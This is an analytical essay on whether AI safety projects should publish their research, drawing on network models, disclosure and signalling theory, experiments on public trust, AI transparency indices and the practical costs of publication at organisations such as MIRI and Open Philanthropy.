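Zollman no longer offers a general rule in his 2025 review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*. Whether more connections help a community form reliable beliefs depends on what the community is trying to learn. The finding that has held up is that a field does better on hard problems when its members try different approaches. Variety hardly matters on easy problems, since most people would find the answer alone.

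The review also explains why a field may end up with too little variety. Whoever explores an unpromising option bears the likely failure alone, while everyone benefits from a success, so individuals explore less than would be best for the group. Sparse communication and unreasonably strong initial opinions can both increase exploration. Both also delay agreement, and some such methods can split a community into hostile camps. In several laboratory experiments, groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better when members saw only some of each other's attempts.

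In all these simulations the researchers show each other their evidence. The results are worse in models where people hear only conclusions. Suppose ten people want to know whether a bag holds more red marbles or more blue ones. Each privately draws three marbles, and then they announce their guesses in turn. The first two each draw two red and one blue, and say "red". The other eight each draw two blue and one red. The third person reasons that the first speaker must have had at least as much evidence for red as the third has for blue, and that the second speaker's guess adds a little more. The third person therefore says "red", and everyone after that does the same for similar reasons, although together the ten drew 18 blue marbles and 12 red ones.

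Everyone in this example acts rationally. Economists call the result an information cascade, and experiments with paid volunteers largely confirm that groups waste information in this way. The ten would have got the right answer if they had shown one another their marbles. When a laboratory announces a conclusion but withholds the data, its readers are in the same position as the later speakers: they can go along with the conclusion but cannot weigh it against what they know.

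Sharing mistakes also does harm, even when the author later corrects them. In a 2021 model, LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor assume that only people who have already accepted a false result will take up the correction and pass it on. Under that assumption, the correction always reaches fewer people than the error did. This is a reason to check a result before publishing it, though checking may require help from outsiders.

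### Programmers who could read each other's code

The researchers in these models work equally hard whatever happens to their results, but real people may put in less effort if a rival can copy them the next day. Boudreau and Lakhani tested this in a TopCoder programming contest with 733 participants (*"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, 2015).

The task came from researchers at Harvard Medical School, who wanted a fast and accurate program for annotating genetic sequences. A computer scored every submission. Boudreau and Lakhani randomly assigned the participants to three groups for two weeks. In the closed group, people could see the others' scores but not their code. In the open group, anyone could read every submission as soon as its author sent it in. The third group followed the closed rules for the first week and the open rules for the second. The total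 prize money was the same for each group, but in the open group half of it went to people whose earlier code had helped the winners.

| | Closed group | Open group |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 |
| People who submitted code | 46 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 99 |
| Average hours worked, by their own account | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 11 |
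| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 94 |
| Best score | 71 | 100 |

Openness reduced effort. Fewer people took part, and those who did made about three submissions each instead of seven. Yet the open group produced a much better program with less than a third as many submissions. Almost all of its active members studied other people's code, looking at an average of 34 submissions each, and the leading solutions improved steadily as people built on them. The gain was among the top solutions, since the typical participant did no better than in the closed group.

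*Social Centralization and Semantic Collapse* (Li, Wu and Evans, 2020) cites this experiment as evidence that communication narrows the range of ideas, since the open group tried 19 approaches and the closed group 27. But the count partly reflects how much code each group wrote. Per submission, the open group tried more than twice as many approaches as the closed group. A safety field that wants variety might therefore do better to bring in more people than to stop its current researchers from talking to each other.

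Boudreau and Lakhani warned against concluding that openness always produces better work, because each set of rules needed many competitors, which made the comparison hard to repeat, and one brilliant programmer could greatly change the best score. They were more confident in the trade-off between effort and reuse. Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues trials of this kind, concludes that early disclosure suits problems with a known workable solution, while a field without one may do better if people finish their work before sharing it.

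The closed group also disclosed its work after two weeks, so the experiment compared early with late publication and did not test permanent secrecy, under which nobody can ever reuse the code. The programmers could also see at once from an automatic score which code was worth copying. Safety researchers have no such score for whether a method will work on a much more capable system, and they may copy a method because a well-known laboratory uses it.

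### When many papers agree

If researchers copy from one another, agreement among them becomes weaker evidence. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2018), in *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results*, tested this on 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene. They compared each claim with a large set of automated experiments run by a US National Institutes of Health programme. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments changed the gene's activity in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

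Claims supported by more papers were generally more likely to replicate, but who had written the papers also mattered. Danchev and colleagues measured how unevenly the work on each claim was spread among its authors, from communities where everyone had written about the same number of papers to centralised ones where a few people had contributed to most of them. In a subset of 2,493 claims with a clear direction, the odds of replication in the most centralised communities were only about a third of those in the least centralised. A widely supported claim that only a centralised community had studied was no more likely to replicate than a claim from a single paper.

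Papers with an author in common agreed about the direction of an effect 98.9 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent for papers with no common author. Some of the extra agreement presumably came from shared methods and assumptions, as with the ten insiders in section 2 who all missed the same flaws. Claims were also more likely to replicate when the teams behind them used different methods and cited different earlier work, although the researchers could not separate these effects from that of centralisation when they analysed all the factors together.

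This study, published in *eLife* in 2019 as *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, was observational. Prominent scientists may have chosen different kinds of claims from everyone else, and the researchers could correct only for the differences they had measured, such as the prominence of the journal and how much a drug's effect varied between cells. Li and colleagues found a related pattern in twenty-first-century physics, where dense and centralised co-authorship was associated with a narrower range of ideas, but they did not try to establish which caused which.

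Every claim in the study came from a published paper, so the evidence is more about independence than openness. It differs from Zollman's simulations, where the number of links caused the harm and unequal connections did none of their own. Still, independent teams can only test claims they have heard of, and the people who test a closed project's claims share its managers and methods. Two safety laboratories that privately exchange staff and drafts may also mistake each other's agreement for confirmation when it is mostly repetition.

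### Secrecy in a crisis and afterwards

Some secret projects have nevertheless succeeded, most famously the one that built the atomic bomb. *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989) offers an explanation. Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor who had chaired a large research laboratory, was writing about military technology in a long peacetime rivalry. He took his title from the physicist Niels Bohr. According to *Secrecy in Science* (Teller, 1987), Bohr suggested after the war that each side should use the weapon it could handle best, which was secrecy for a dictatorship and openness for a democracy.

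Kantrowitz started from Karl Popper's view that science advances by trying out new ideas and eliminating errors. He argued that secrecy slows both. People at the top of an organisation seldom welcome an unexpected idea from below, so its inventor usually has to win support outside first, which is hard if the project is secret. He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anybody powerful, from "cherished errors", which powerful people want to keep for money, politics or prestige. In open science, critics attack a cherished error at meetings and in journals, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political fight, which the stronger side wins whatever the technical merits.

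Even without a shared blind spot, members of a closed team who see an error may be unable to get it corrected. They cannot appeal to outside experts, and their careers depend on the people who would have to admit the mistake.

Kantrowitz thought the damage from secrecy grows over time. People in a secret organisation notice that a colleague has used classification to hide a failure or beat a rival department, without consequence. Others do the same until it becomes normal. President Reagan's 1982 order forbade officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment, and Kantrowitz took the list as a sign of what officials were tempted to do.

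Kantrowitz believed that secrecy can work in an emergency because such habits take years to spread. A new organisation recruits people who learned their standards in open science and will not tolerate such abuses, so for a while it has both good judgement and the advantage of surprise. He was convinced that the Second World War would have gone quite differently if the United States had entered it with an old, well-developed system of secrecy. A safety project founded by academics may do well in its first closed years for the same reason, and its leaders may mistake this for proof that staying closed does no harm.

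Kantrowitz accepted that some things should stay secret, such as the positions of a navy's submarines and the designs of missile decoys. He proposed running cheap, unclassified research programmes alongside the secret ones and independent of them, so that the public could judge the basic science. His example was cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), had objected that a handful of academic mathematicians might show other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz replied that Inman was assuming the best secret programmes abroad would miss what a few people working openly would find. If so, the NSA's own secret programme might be missing things too.

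The reply is clever, but Inman's worry also makes sense if the NSA was ahead of everyone else and did not want others to catch up. The agency probably knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method for attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. It had worked in secret for decades by then, so the fresh habits of an emergency are unlikely to explain this success.

There are other reasons to doubt the theory. Kantrowitz gave few examples and no measurements, and he admitted that researchers, himself included, start with a strong bias towards openness. He noted that technology had advanced fastest in the open societies of western Europe and America, but those societies also had wealth and competitive markets. Private companies develop most of their products in secret, and many do it well for a long time, perhaps because customers reject bad products even if no outsider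 saw the designs. A safety project that neither sells nor publishes anything lacks both customers and outside critics to check its work.

Kantrowitz argued that the harm from secrecy, through lost criticism and some hidden waste, grows every year. This claim matters most for policy, but it is also the hardest to test. Defence contractors and intelligence agencies did not obviously get worse between the 1950s and the 1980s, but their budgets and staff changed too, and outsiders know little about their failures. If the harm stays roughly constant, a project can remain closed for as long as the benefits outweigh it. If the harm grows, a project should set a date for reopening its research before closing it, while its members can still be trusted to judge the question fairly.

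## Publication as a signal of motives, and whether it earns trust

Outsiders have to guess whether the developers of a closed project have good intentions. In an early LessWrong discussion of openness in AI, a commenter argued that sharing research makes this easier to judge. On this argument, well-intentioned developers want to form a large network so that they can build powerful AI together before anyone with worse aims does. They need a way to recognise each other, and promises don't help because anyone can make them. Giving away useful research is more credible because it requires a sacrifice. A developer who shares nothing looks selfish to those who share, and gets no technical help from them.

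Another participant objected that selfish developers would take what the network published and give nothing back. The commenter agreed that these developers would get some free code, but thought they would lose more by being left out of the network. The commenter argued that they could only get in by pretending to be well-meaning, and that people are naturally good at spotting lies. That seems optimistic when the developer may be a company with a press office. A participant was also more afraid of well-meaning developers who make mistakes than of malicious ones, and a developer's generosity is little evidence that its design is sound.

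Secret projects face a matching dilemma. The Singularity Institute needed donors and researchers to take it seriously, but it might consider the results most likely to persuade them too dangerous to release. One commenter imagined a donor politely backing away on hearing that the Institute's progress was excellent and entirely secret. The donor's caution makes sense because outsiders cannot easily tell such a project from one with no results (see section 1).

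Private contact can partly solve this problem. One donor to MIRI, as the Institute was by then called, had talked with its researchers several times over about three years and had read only a fraction of its papers. But few people can have such conversations. A commenter pointed out that very large donors would probably get private explanations anyway, while smaller ones would judge MIRI by what they could read online.

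### When the cost of publishing separates projects

People find it hard to reveal private information credibly when others know they have a reason to misrepresent it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, an article on international politics, treats this as a problem that can end in war. A costly signal solves it if the act costs more to those who lack the trait it is meant to show. Publication separates sincere projects from insincere ones only if:

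Cost to a sincere project < gain from being trusted < cost to an insincere project

Suppose that outsiders trust any project that publishes, and that their trust is worth 10 units in money, recruits and goodwill. The burden of publishing is 4 units for a sincere project and 15 for an insincere one, perhaps because readers would see that the insincere project had skipped the safety work.

Sincere project: 10 − 4 = 6, so it publishes

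Insincere project: 10 − 15 = −5, so it stays silent

Outsiders can then tell the two apart. But if the insincere project finds a way to publish for 6 units, it gains 10 − 6 = 4 and publishes too, so outsiders can no longer infer anything about motives from publication.

Outsiders may notice the imitation and trust publishers less, which makes imitation less attractive. If half of all projects are sincere and the gain shrinks in proportion to trust, more insincere projects will publish until the gain falls to 6, which equals what they lose by publishing. At that point two thirds of them publish, and a project that publishes is 60 per cent likely to be sincere, only slightly above the 50 per cent that outsiders started with.

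Writing papers takes sincere and insincere projects about the same amount of time, so the effort reveals little about their motives. Giving away a commercial lead is more revealing, because it should hurt a project that wants to win a race more than one that wants everybody to build safely. But an insincere project can avoid most of that loss by publishing its safety papers and withholding the work that makes its systems more powerful, so a long list of safety papers is a weaker sign of good motives than it looks.

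Publication can also fail as a signal because sincere projects stay silent. Suppose publishing a dangerous result would earn a project trust worth 10. A sincere project might put the downside of publishing at 4 before considering the harm to other people and at 12 after, so it would not publish. An insincere project that ignores this harm and puts the downside at 6 would publish the same result. Publishing a result that carries a serious information hazard may therefore be evidence of carelessness, and outsiders who reward every disclosure would be rewarding the wrong projects.

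*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) notes that competition may keep even well-intentioned companies from adopting better practices if their rivals do not. It suggests that regulators look for the signals most closely associated with good behaviour, and that signals can reinforce each other across an industry. If every developer has to publish the same safety tests, a sincere one no longer falls behind by doing so. But publication would then be weaker evidence of a company's motives, because insincere companies would have to publish too.

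### What outsiders should infer from silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately gave a reason to treat silence as bad news. Suppose five projects have each tested the safety of their systems and scored 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. They can hide a score but cannot lie about it, because anyone can check a published result. If all five stay silent, outsiders will assume each scored the average, 60. The projects with 80 and 100 do better by publishing. The average of the remaining three is 40, so the project with 60 publishes too. That leaves an average of 30, so the project with 40 also publishes. Only the project with 20 has no reason to publish, and outsiders can infer its score from its silence.

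The argument assumes that publishing has little downside, that outsiders think the steps through, and that they know a result exists. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when outsiders don't know whether a result exists, projects with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for projects with no results. Suppose there are five more projects that have not run the test and would also score 60 on average. If the projects with 20 and 40 stay silent too, the average for the seven silent projects is (5 × 60 + 20 + 40) / 7, or about 51. The project with 60 still publishes, but outsiders now rate the worst project at 51 instead of 20. The untested projects suffer because outsiders rate them at 51 too.

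Secrecy makes this problem worse because outsiders do not know which experiments a project has run, so the project can publish favourable results and withhold the rest. Suppose a safety method does nothing, but each test has a one in five chance of making it look useful. A project that runs 20 tests can expect about four good results. If it publishes only those four, readers will wrongly conclude that the method works, even if every number is accurate and every paper passes review.

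The remedy is to let outsiders know what to expect. A project can announce its tests before running them, which scientists call preregistration, so that readers notice when a result is missing. It can also promise to report every result of a certain kind, including failures. If a result is too dangerous to publish, the project can say that the result exists and have an outsider confirm the reason for withholding it.

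Many people trust what scientists tell them but suspect that organisations keep some findings from being published. In *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress*, 84 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat confident that scientists provide trustworthy information about the subjects they study, but 70 per cent thought that scientists would not publish a finding that went against the interests of the organisation running the study.

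The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. This is a fairly clean test of openness, because these developers clearly have something to disclose. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reviewed five published summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and gave four of them a passing grade. As of March 2026 they had found none from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. Since small teams had managed to publish summaries, the work involved is a weak reason for larger developers not to.

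Blankvoort and colleagues think developers became more secretive about data to gain a competitive advantage and avoid legal liability. The missing summaries may therefore be a sign of copyright or privacy problems, and only weak evidence of how carefully a company would handle a dangerous system.

### How AI companies try to show good intentions

In 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the theory to AI. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it fails to keep its word. The price may be political, reputational or monetary. This differs a little from the definition above, since the penalty comes from breaking a commitment. CSET lists four ways to create such a cost:

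| Mechanism | How the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | It makes a public commitment and loses standing if it breaks it | A promise to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | It pays from the start | Building large facilities for testing |
| Installment costs | It keeps paying in the future | Continued verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | It pays at first but may recover the money | Investing in more interpretable models |

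Publishing a result signals a project's motives mainly because the project gives up information it cannot take back. A promise to publish future results signals them by committing the project, but this works only if someone will notice and object when the papers stop. A project that wants long-term trust needs something like this promise, because even a paper that gives away a lot of valuable information is little evidence of what the project will do once it has something more valuable to hide.

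CSET's third case study covers companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots. One of them, Anthropic, delayed releasing its model Claude until another company had put out a similarly capable product. CSET reads the delay as a signal, made through installment costs, that Anthropic would not join the kind of frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to have set off. Anthropic plausibly lost publicity and investment by waiting, and a company interested only in winning would have been less willing to give those up.

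Commenters on LessWrong disputed how much the delay achieved. One believed that word of Claude's abilities had reached people at OpenAI anyway, and suspected, with about 30 per cent confidence, that this had encouraged OpenAI to build ChatGPT. Another replied that Anthropic could have shown real restraint even if its existence made OpenAI feel more pressure. Both could be right, since a signal can be honest and have little effect. A later critic complained that Anthropic had led early investors and staff to expect it not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, and had then released models it described as frontier models. If so, people had treated the delay as a commitment when it was evidence of the company's priorities at the time.

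The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not intend to release to the public. The company had concluded that the model's cybersecurity abilities made a broad release irresponsible, and offered access to selected technology partners. Holding back a finished product costs sales, which counts in the company's favour. But by publishing the card, Anthropic also told customers and investors that it had built its most capable model yet. A company that cared only about its reputation might have done much the same, so the likelihood ratio is probably above 1, but it is hard to say by how much.

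Promises seem to be even weaker evidence of a company's motives. In July 2026, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on the latest safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies. No company scored above a C+, and the evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. A public commitment constrains a company only if breaking it would do the company serious harm. If a company can quietly revise its promises without losing many customers or staff, those promises reveal little about its motives, whatever it intended when it made them.

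#### The Transparency Index

The most detailed measure of what AI companies disclose is an index that researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering such things as training data, computing power, risk tests and how people use the models. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that others can build on.)

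| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Contacted companies that agreed to submit a report | Not asked | 74% | 30% |

The fall in 2025 is partly because the researchers changed the indicators, raised the standard for several of them and added companies that scored badly. However, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that seven of the nine companies scored in both years lost points, including Meta, which lost 29, and Mistral, which lost 37. Some companies stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

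The index gives little reason to think that the most careful developers score highest, as they should if openness were a reliable sign of concern for safety. IBM scored 95, well ahead of everyone else, and the top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which may want documentation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to aim for a high one. That resembles the case where both kinds of project publish and nobody learns much about their motives.

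Publishing one important thing does not make a company open about the rest. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models, yet scored only 32 and 26 on the index. Because the index measures disclosure, a company could score well by fully documenting a reckless programme, while a careful safety project would lose points for withholding dangerous methods.

### Experiments on openness and trust

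The signalling model assumes that the audience draws sensible conclusions, but real readers may dislike bad news or miss the signal. *Signaling the trustworthiness of science* does report some evidence that people value openness. In a 2019 telephone survey of 1,253 American adults, 68 per cent said that whether scientists make their data and methods available matters when deciding whether to believe a finding. But only 7 per cent of the people contacted took part, and what people say matters to them may not be what affects their trust.

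#### Candour about vaccines

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities had to decide how openly to discuss the drawbacks of new vaccines. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, by Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), tested the effects of candour in preregistered experiments. More than 13,000 people took part, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

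Clear information about a vaccine's negative features made people less willing to accept it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it reduced trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

The result distinguishes trust in a safety project from approval of its method, which the project's leaders may confuse. If they publish evidence that their method often fails, readers may trust them more as a source but like the method less. Whether the project sees this as a success could depend on whether it wants approval for its plan or wants people to believe its future warnings.

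Candour does not always reduce approval by much. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a British trial from April 2021 that compared a persuasive message about COVID vaccines with a balanced one that gave benefits, risks and the quality of the evidence. Readers overall found the balanced message no less trustworthy, and those who had started out neutral or negative found it slightly more so. A project most needs to win over people like these, since its supporters already trust it. People who had heard confident claims about vaccines also lost trust when conflicting information appeared, but a warning about uncertainty reduced this loss.

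#### Stating uncertainty

Researchers often fear that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. Participants read short news-style texts on subjects such as unemployment, climate change and migration. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 people out of work in Britain. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower.

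The next table combines the four experiments. Each entry is the difference from people who saw no uncertainty, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

| Effect on | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

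Readers who saw a range understood that the number was uncertain, and their trust in whoever had produced it hardly changed. Vague words about the uncertainty reduced trust more. In the migration experiment, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

The researchers then worked with the BBC, which randomly showed readers of its news website different versions of an article on unemployment. Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, adding a range of 3.7 to 4.1 per cent to the reported rate of 3.9 made the figure seem slightly less certain, but had no significant effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians. Those readers already trusted the statisticians a good deal, so a less respected organisation might get a different response. *The effects of communicating uncertainty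 around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment with 10,519 people. In that experiment, a range slightly reduced trust in the number and again had no effect on trust in its source.

Together these results show that a project can publish a result with honest error bars and expect to lose very little trust, so fear of losing trust is a poor reason to stay silent. They do not show that admitting uncertainty earns trust. In the second online experiment, van der Bles and colleagues also made the range half as wide or twice as wide, and the number seemed about equally uncertain to readers. A project that admits to very large doubts may therefore get no more credit, or blame, than one that admits to small ones.

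An organisation can also mislead people by exaggerating uncertainty. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its statement on vaccines and autism to stress that nobody could rule out a link, although scientists agree that there is none. In a survey of nearly 3,000 Americans, the new wording encouraged mistrust and reluctance to vaccinate, according to BNITM, a German institute for tropical medicine. The researchers recommend stating uncertainty in proportion to everything else that is known (University of Copenhagen, 2026), and do not see the result as a case against openness. A safety laboratory could mislead people in the same way if it mentioned a remote danger without saying how remote it is.

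#### Open science

Publishing data and methods is closer to what a safety project has to decide. Rosman, Bosnjak and colleagues (2022), in *Open Science and public trust in science*, surveyed 504 people in Germany, most of whom said that open practices were important and increased their trust in scientists. They also ran an experiment in which another 588 people read descriptions of research that either mentioned such practices or did not. The effects were less consistent, and *The societal impact of Open Science*, a literature review, calls them inconclusive.

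Rosman and colleagues had also expected openness to reduce people's distrust of privately funded research, but found no evidence that it did. Most frontier AI research takes place in private companies, so this is discouraging for a laboratory that hopes publishing will offset distrust of its commercial interests.

Other experiments have been more favourable. The same review describes preregistered experiments in which Americans judged open research and the people who did it more credible and trustworthy. *Do Open-Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists* (2022) tested whether small badges marking open practices affected trust among 270 student teachers, 250 social scientists and 257 members of the public, and found an effect in all three groups.

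The results may be mixed because most people do not know what open science is. ZBW's *Open Science and the trust of the public in science* concluded from Rosman's work that openness can increase trust if someone explains it. A survey experiment in Austria tested this with 276 people, but a short introduction to open science did not produce the expected gain in trust, according to an abstract from SIPS (2025), a psychology conference. The sample was small, and a fuller explanation might still work.

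Openness can even reduce trust. *No harm in being self-corrective* describes an earlier study in which people trusted psychology less after learning about proposed reforms, perhaps because they were unpleasantly surprised that researchers were not already working that way. The article itself found that researchers who criticised their past work and planned to do better seemed more trustworthy. A laboratory that announces it will start publishing safety tests might get either reaction, depending on whether readers had assumed it already did.

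None of these experiments was about AI developers, and most of the participants read a short text about people they would never meet. A safety project also needs the trust of other laboratories, recruits and funders, who can read its papers closely and talk to its staff. Publication may persuade these groups more than it persuades the public. The public's view still matters if it shapes regulation. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that only 31 per cent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, the lowest share among the countries surveyed. However, people who distrust regulators do not necessarily trust companies more.

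### Being trusted and deserving trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, a series of BBC radio talks, that demands for transparency can damage the trust they are supposed to protect. She observed that public bodies had become much more open without becoming more trusted. In her view, the main threat to trust is deception, which transparency does not prevent. People who know that everything they write will become public may write for show, leaving out frank judgements and producing large amounts of material that nobody can assess.

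The Transparency Index, by Wan and colleagues, found that companies publish many evaluations of their models, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model can score well on questions that were in its training data. Companies that wrote their own reports for the index and engaged with it more scored considerably higher, so a score partly measures the effort a company puts into reporting.

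O'Neill's objection does not show that closed organisations deceive people less. It applies mainly to material that readers cannot check, and a project can choose to publish material that they can, such as code or a proof. Rules about what to report make it harder to publish for show, but they may encourage people to improve whatever the rules measure. Someone then has to keep revising the rules, as happened with the index in 2025.

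In *Transparency Is Surveillance*, C. Thi Nguyen argues that transparency can undermine expertise. Experts often act for reasons that only other experts can understand. If they must justify themselves to the public, they can invent reasons that outsiders will accept, which is deceptive, or limit themselves to actions that outsiders will understand, which wastes their expertise. Nguyen accepts that transparency helps to expose bias and corruption, but he argues that the same scrutiny also restricts honest experts, so an institution has to weigh that benefit against the harm.

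Some of MIRI's supporters discussed a very similar problem before it made its research private by default. A member of its board favoured explaining research already under way, which helps others and can reveal weak foundations, but she worried about researchers choosing work because it will be easy to explain. She thought that in a young field the most promising idea may take years to become clear, and a researcher who needs to impress funders every few months may drop it.

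The donor who had talked with MIRI's researchers replied that they should give their real reason for an assumption, even if it was a slightly incoherent intuition. This is a good answer to the charge of deception, because experts can publish their real reasons even when other reasons would be more persuasive to outsiders. It helps less when an expert's budget depends on persuading those outsiders. A project can reduce this pressure by explaining its technical choices to other specialists and giving the public information it can judge more easily, such as its funding, its record of keeping promises and the number of tests it ran.

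O'Neill also distinguished trust, which is other people's attitude towards a project, from trustworthiness, which depends on whether the project is honest, competent and reliable. Outsiders can mistakenly trust a project that does not deserve it or distrust one that does. A campaign to increase trust makes the second mistake less common but the first more common. The experiments above all measured trust. They cannot show whether people who trusted an open source were right to, because the researchers wrote or chose the messages themselves.

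A project could therefore publish a great deal, gain trust and remain careless. It could also lose trust by reporting an accident that a less honest rival would have hidden. Outsiders need a way to make their trust depend on the facts, which requires different evidence for different questions. The sacrifices a project makes to publish may show that it is sincere, but only someone who works through the paper can tell whether the researchers are competent.

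## What publication costs in time, focus and reputation

Outsiders can judge a project's competence only if someone writes up the work in a form they can follow. Even when the information is harmless, staff have to spend a lot of time writing and revising the text, checking it with the people it names, and answering critics. Opponents may quote it against them, and publishing it may strain their relations with the insiders whose advice they most need.

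### Writing, formatting and review

Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, reported that he had spent more than 70 hours writing and revising two blog posts on the risks of advanced AI, and that many other people had also spent time on them. The posts gave only a broad outline of Open Philanthropy's thinking, which drew on many long conversations with experts. He judged that explaining that thinking fully in public would be prohibitively difficult.

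Academic papers take extra work, and some of it, such as formatting, can do little to improve the arguments. *Scientific sinkhole* cites an earlier survey in which researchers spent a median of 14 hours formatting each manuscript for a journal, or 52 hours per person per year.

In March 2011, before he worked at the Singularity Institute, Luke Muehlhauser urged it to publish in mainstream journals. He argued that donors would take it more seriously, it would look more credible, its staff could stop answering the same questions repeatedly, and other researchers might understand the problems well enough to help. In April he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where the Institute worked, and within weeks of seeing it from the inside he began to argue the opposite.

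In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser described several drawbacks of publishing in journals. He said that more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts than read the journals, and that reviewers were biased and disliked ideas that sounded strange. He also said that publication took between four months and two years, and that often most of an author's work came after a journal had accepted the article, in dozens of hours of small changes.

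These objections apply to journals, so most of the case for openness still stands. Muehlhauser wanted the Institute to publish more, mainly as blog posts and working papers. His model was the Polymath Project of 2009, in which the mathematician Tim Gowers posted an unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments. Gowers then announced that he was confident they had solved the problem and a harder one, though months of tidying up remained. But Gowers was famous and his problem was precise, so an obscure project with vaguer questions should expect less help.

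Even informal writing takes someone's time. Muehlhauser estimated that the Institute had finished the thinking for 30 to 40 papers that nobody had time to write. Outsiders could not check that estimate, because the ideas existed only in emails, blog posts and people's heads.

Peer review also takes the time of people who did not write the paper. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated how much. They began with the 4,701,988 journal articles that one large database listed for 2020. They assumed that journals accept 55 per cent of the submissions they send to reviewers, which implies another 3,847,081 that reviewers read and journals rejected. They allowed three reviews for each accepted article, two for each rejected one, and six hours per review:

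Reviews: 4,701,988 × 3 + 3,847,081 × 2 = 21,800,126

Hours: 21,800,126 × 6 = about 130.8 million

That is about 28 hours of reviewing for every article published, including the reviews of rejected submissions. The total is rough because the number of reviews per article is an industry guess and the six hours come from reviewers' own reports. The total also leaves out conference papers, which are common in AI research. Aczel and colleagues think the true figure is higher.

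Peer review takes up reviewers' time rather than the authors', so a project that thinks only of its own budget can ignore it. In a small field, however, most of the people able to review a safety paper would otherwise be doing safety research.

### People named in the text and people who read it

GiveWell and Open Philanthropy could also hardly explain their own decisions without describing another organisation. Karnofsky (2014) wrote in *Challenges of Transparency* that a draft about a grant could lead to weeks or even months of discussion with the recipient. GiveWell let charities comment on drafts and remove private information. A charity under consideration could also pull out, sometimes after seeing a draft, and GiveWell would then publish only that it had declined to take part. Without these protections, good organisations might have avoided working with GiveWell. A safety project that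 tests another company's AI system, or reports a failure in a shared experiment, faces much the same problem.

Concern for reputation slowed the writing further. Most readers rely on an organisation's record and check only a few claims, so one careless page can damage their trust in all the others. GiveWell had most of its public pages checked by a staff member who had not written them, and staff revised the wording until readers could tell a guess from a well-supported claim. Karnofsky recalled another funder who preferred not to publish any reasoning because it would not meet academic standards. A project with high standards may therefore publish less than a careless one.

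Some of this time was well spent. Karnofsky found that charities often corrected GiveWell on important points while negotiating over a draft, and that writing for the public made the staff's own thinking clearer. He counted much of the work as research. He also thought openness would have taken far less effort if it had been common, since staff had to explain to each new partner what they intended to publish and why. In 2014 he still believed the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

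By 2016 the balance had shifted against openness, partly because Open Philanthropy had changed how it wrote up grants. Previously, the person responsible for a grant had written one document that both recommended it to colleagues and explained it to the public. Under the new system, that person wrote only for colleagues, and other staff wrote the public version. This saved time overall, but writing the public version no longer helped anyone inside the organisation to think, so the time it took could be justified only by the benefits of openness.

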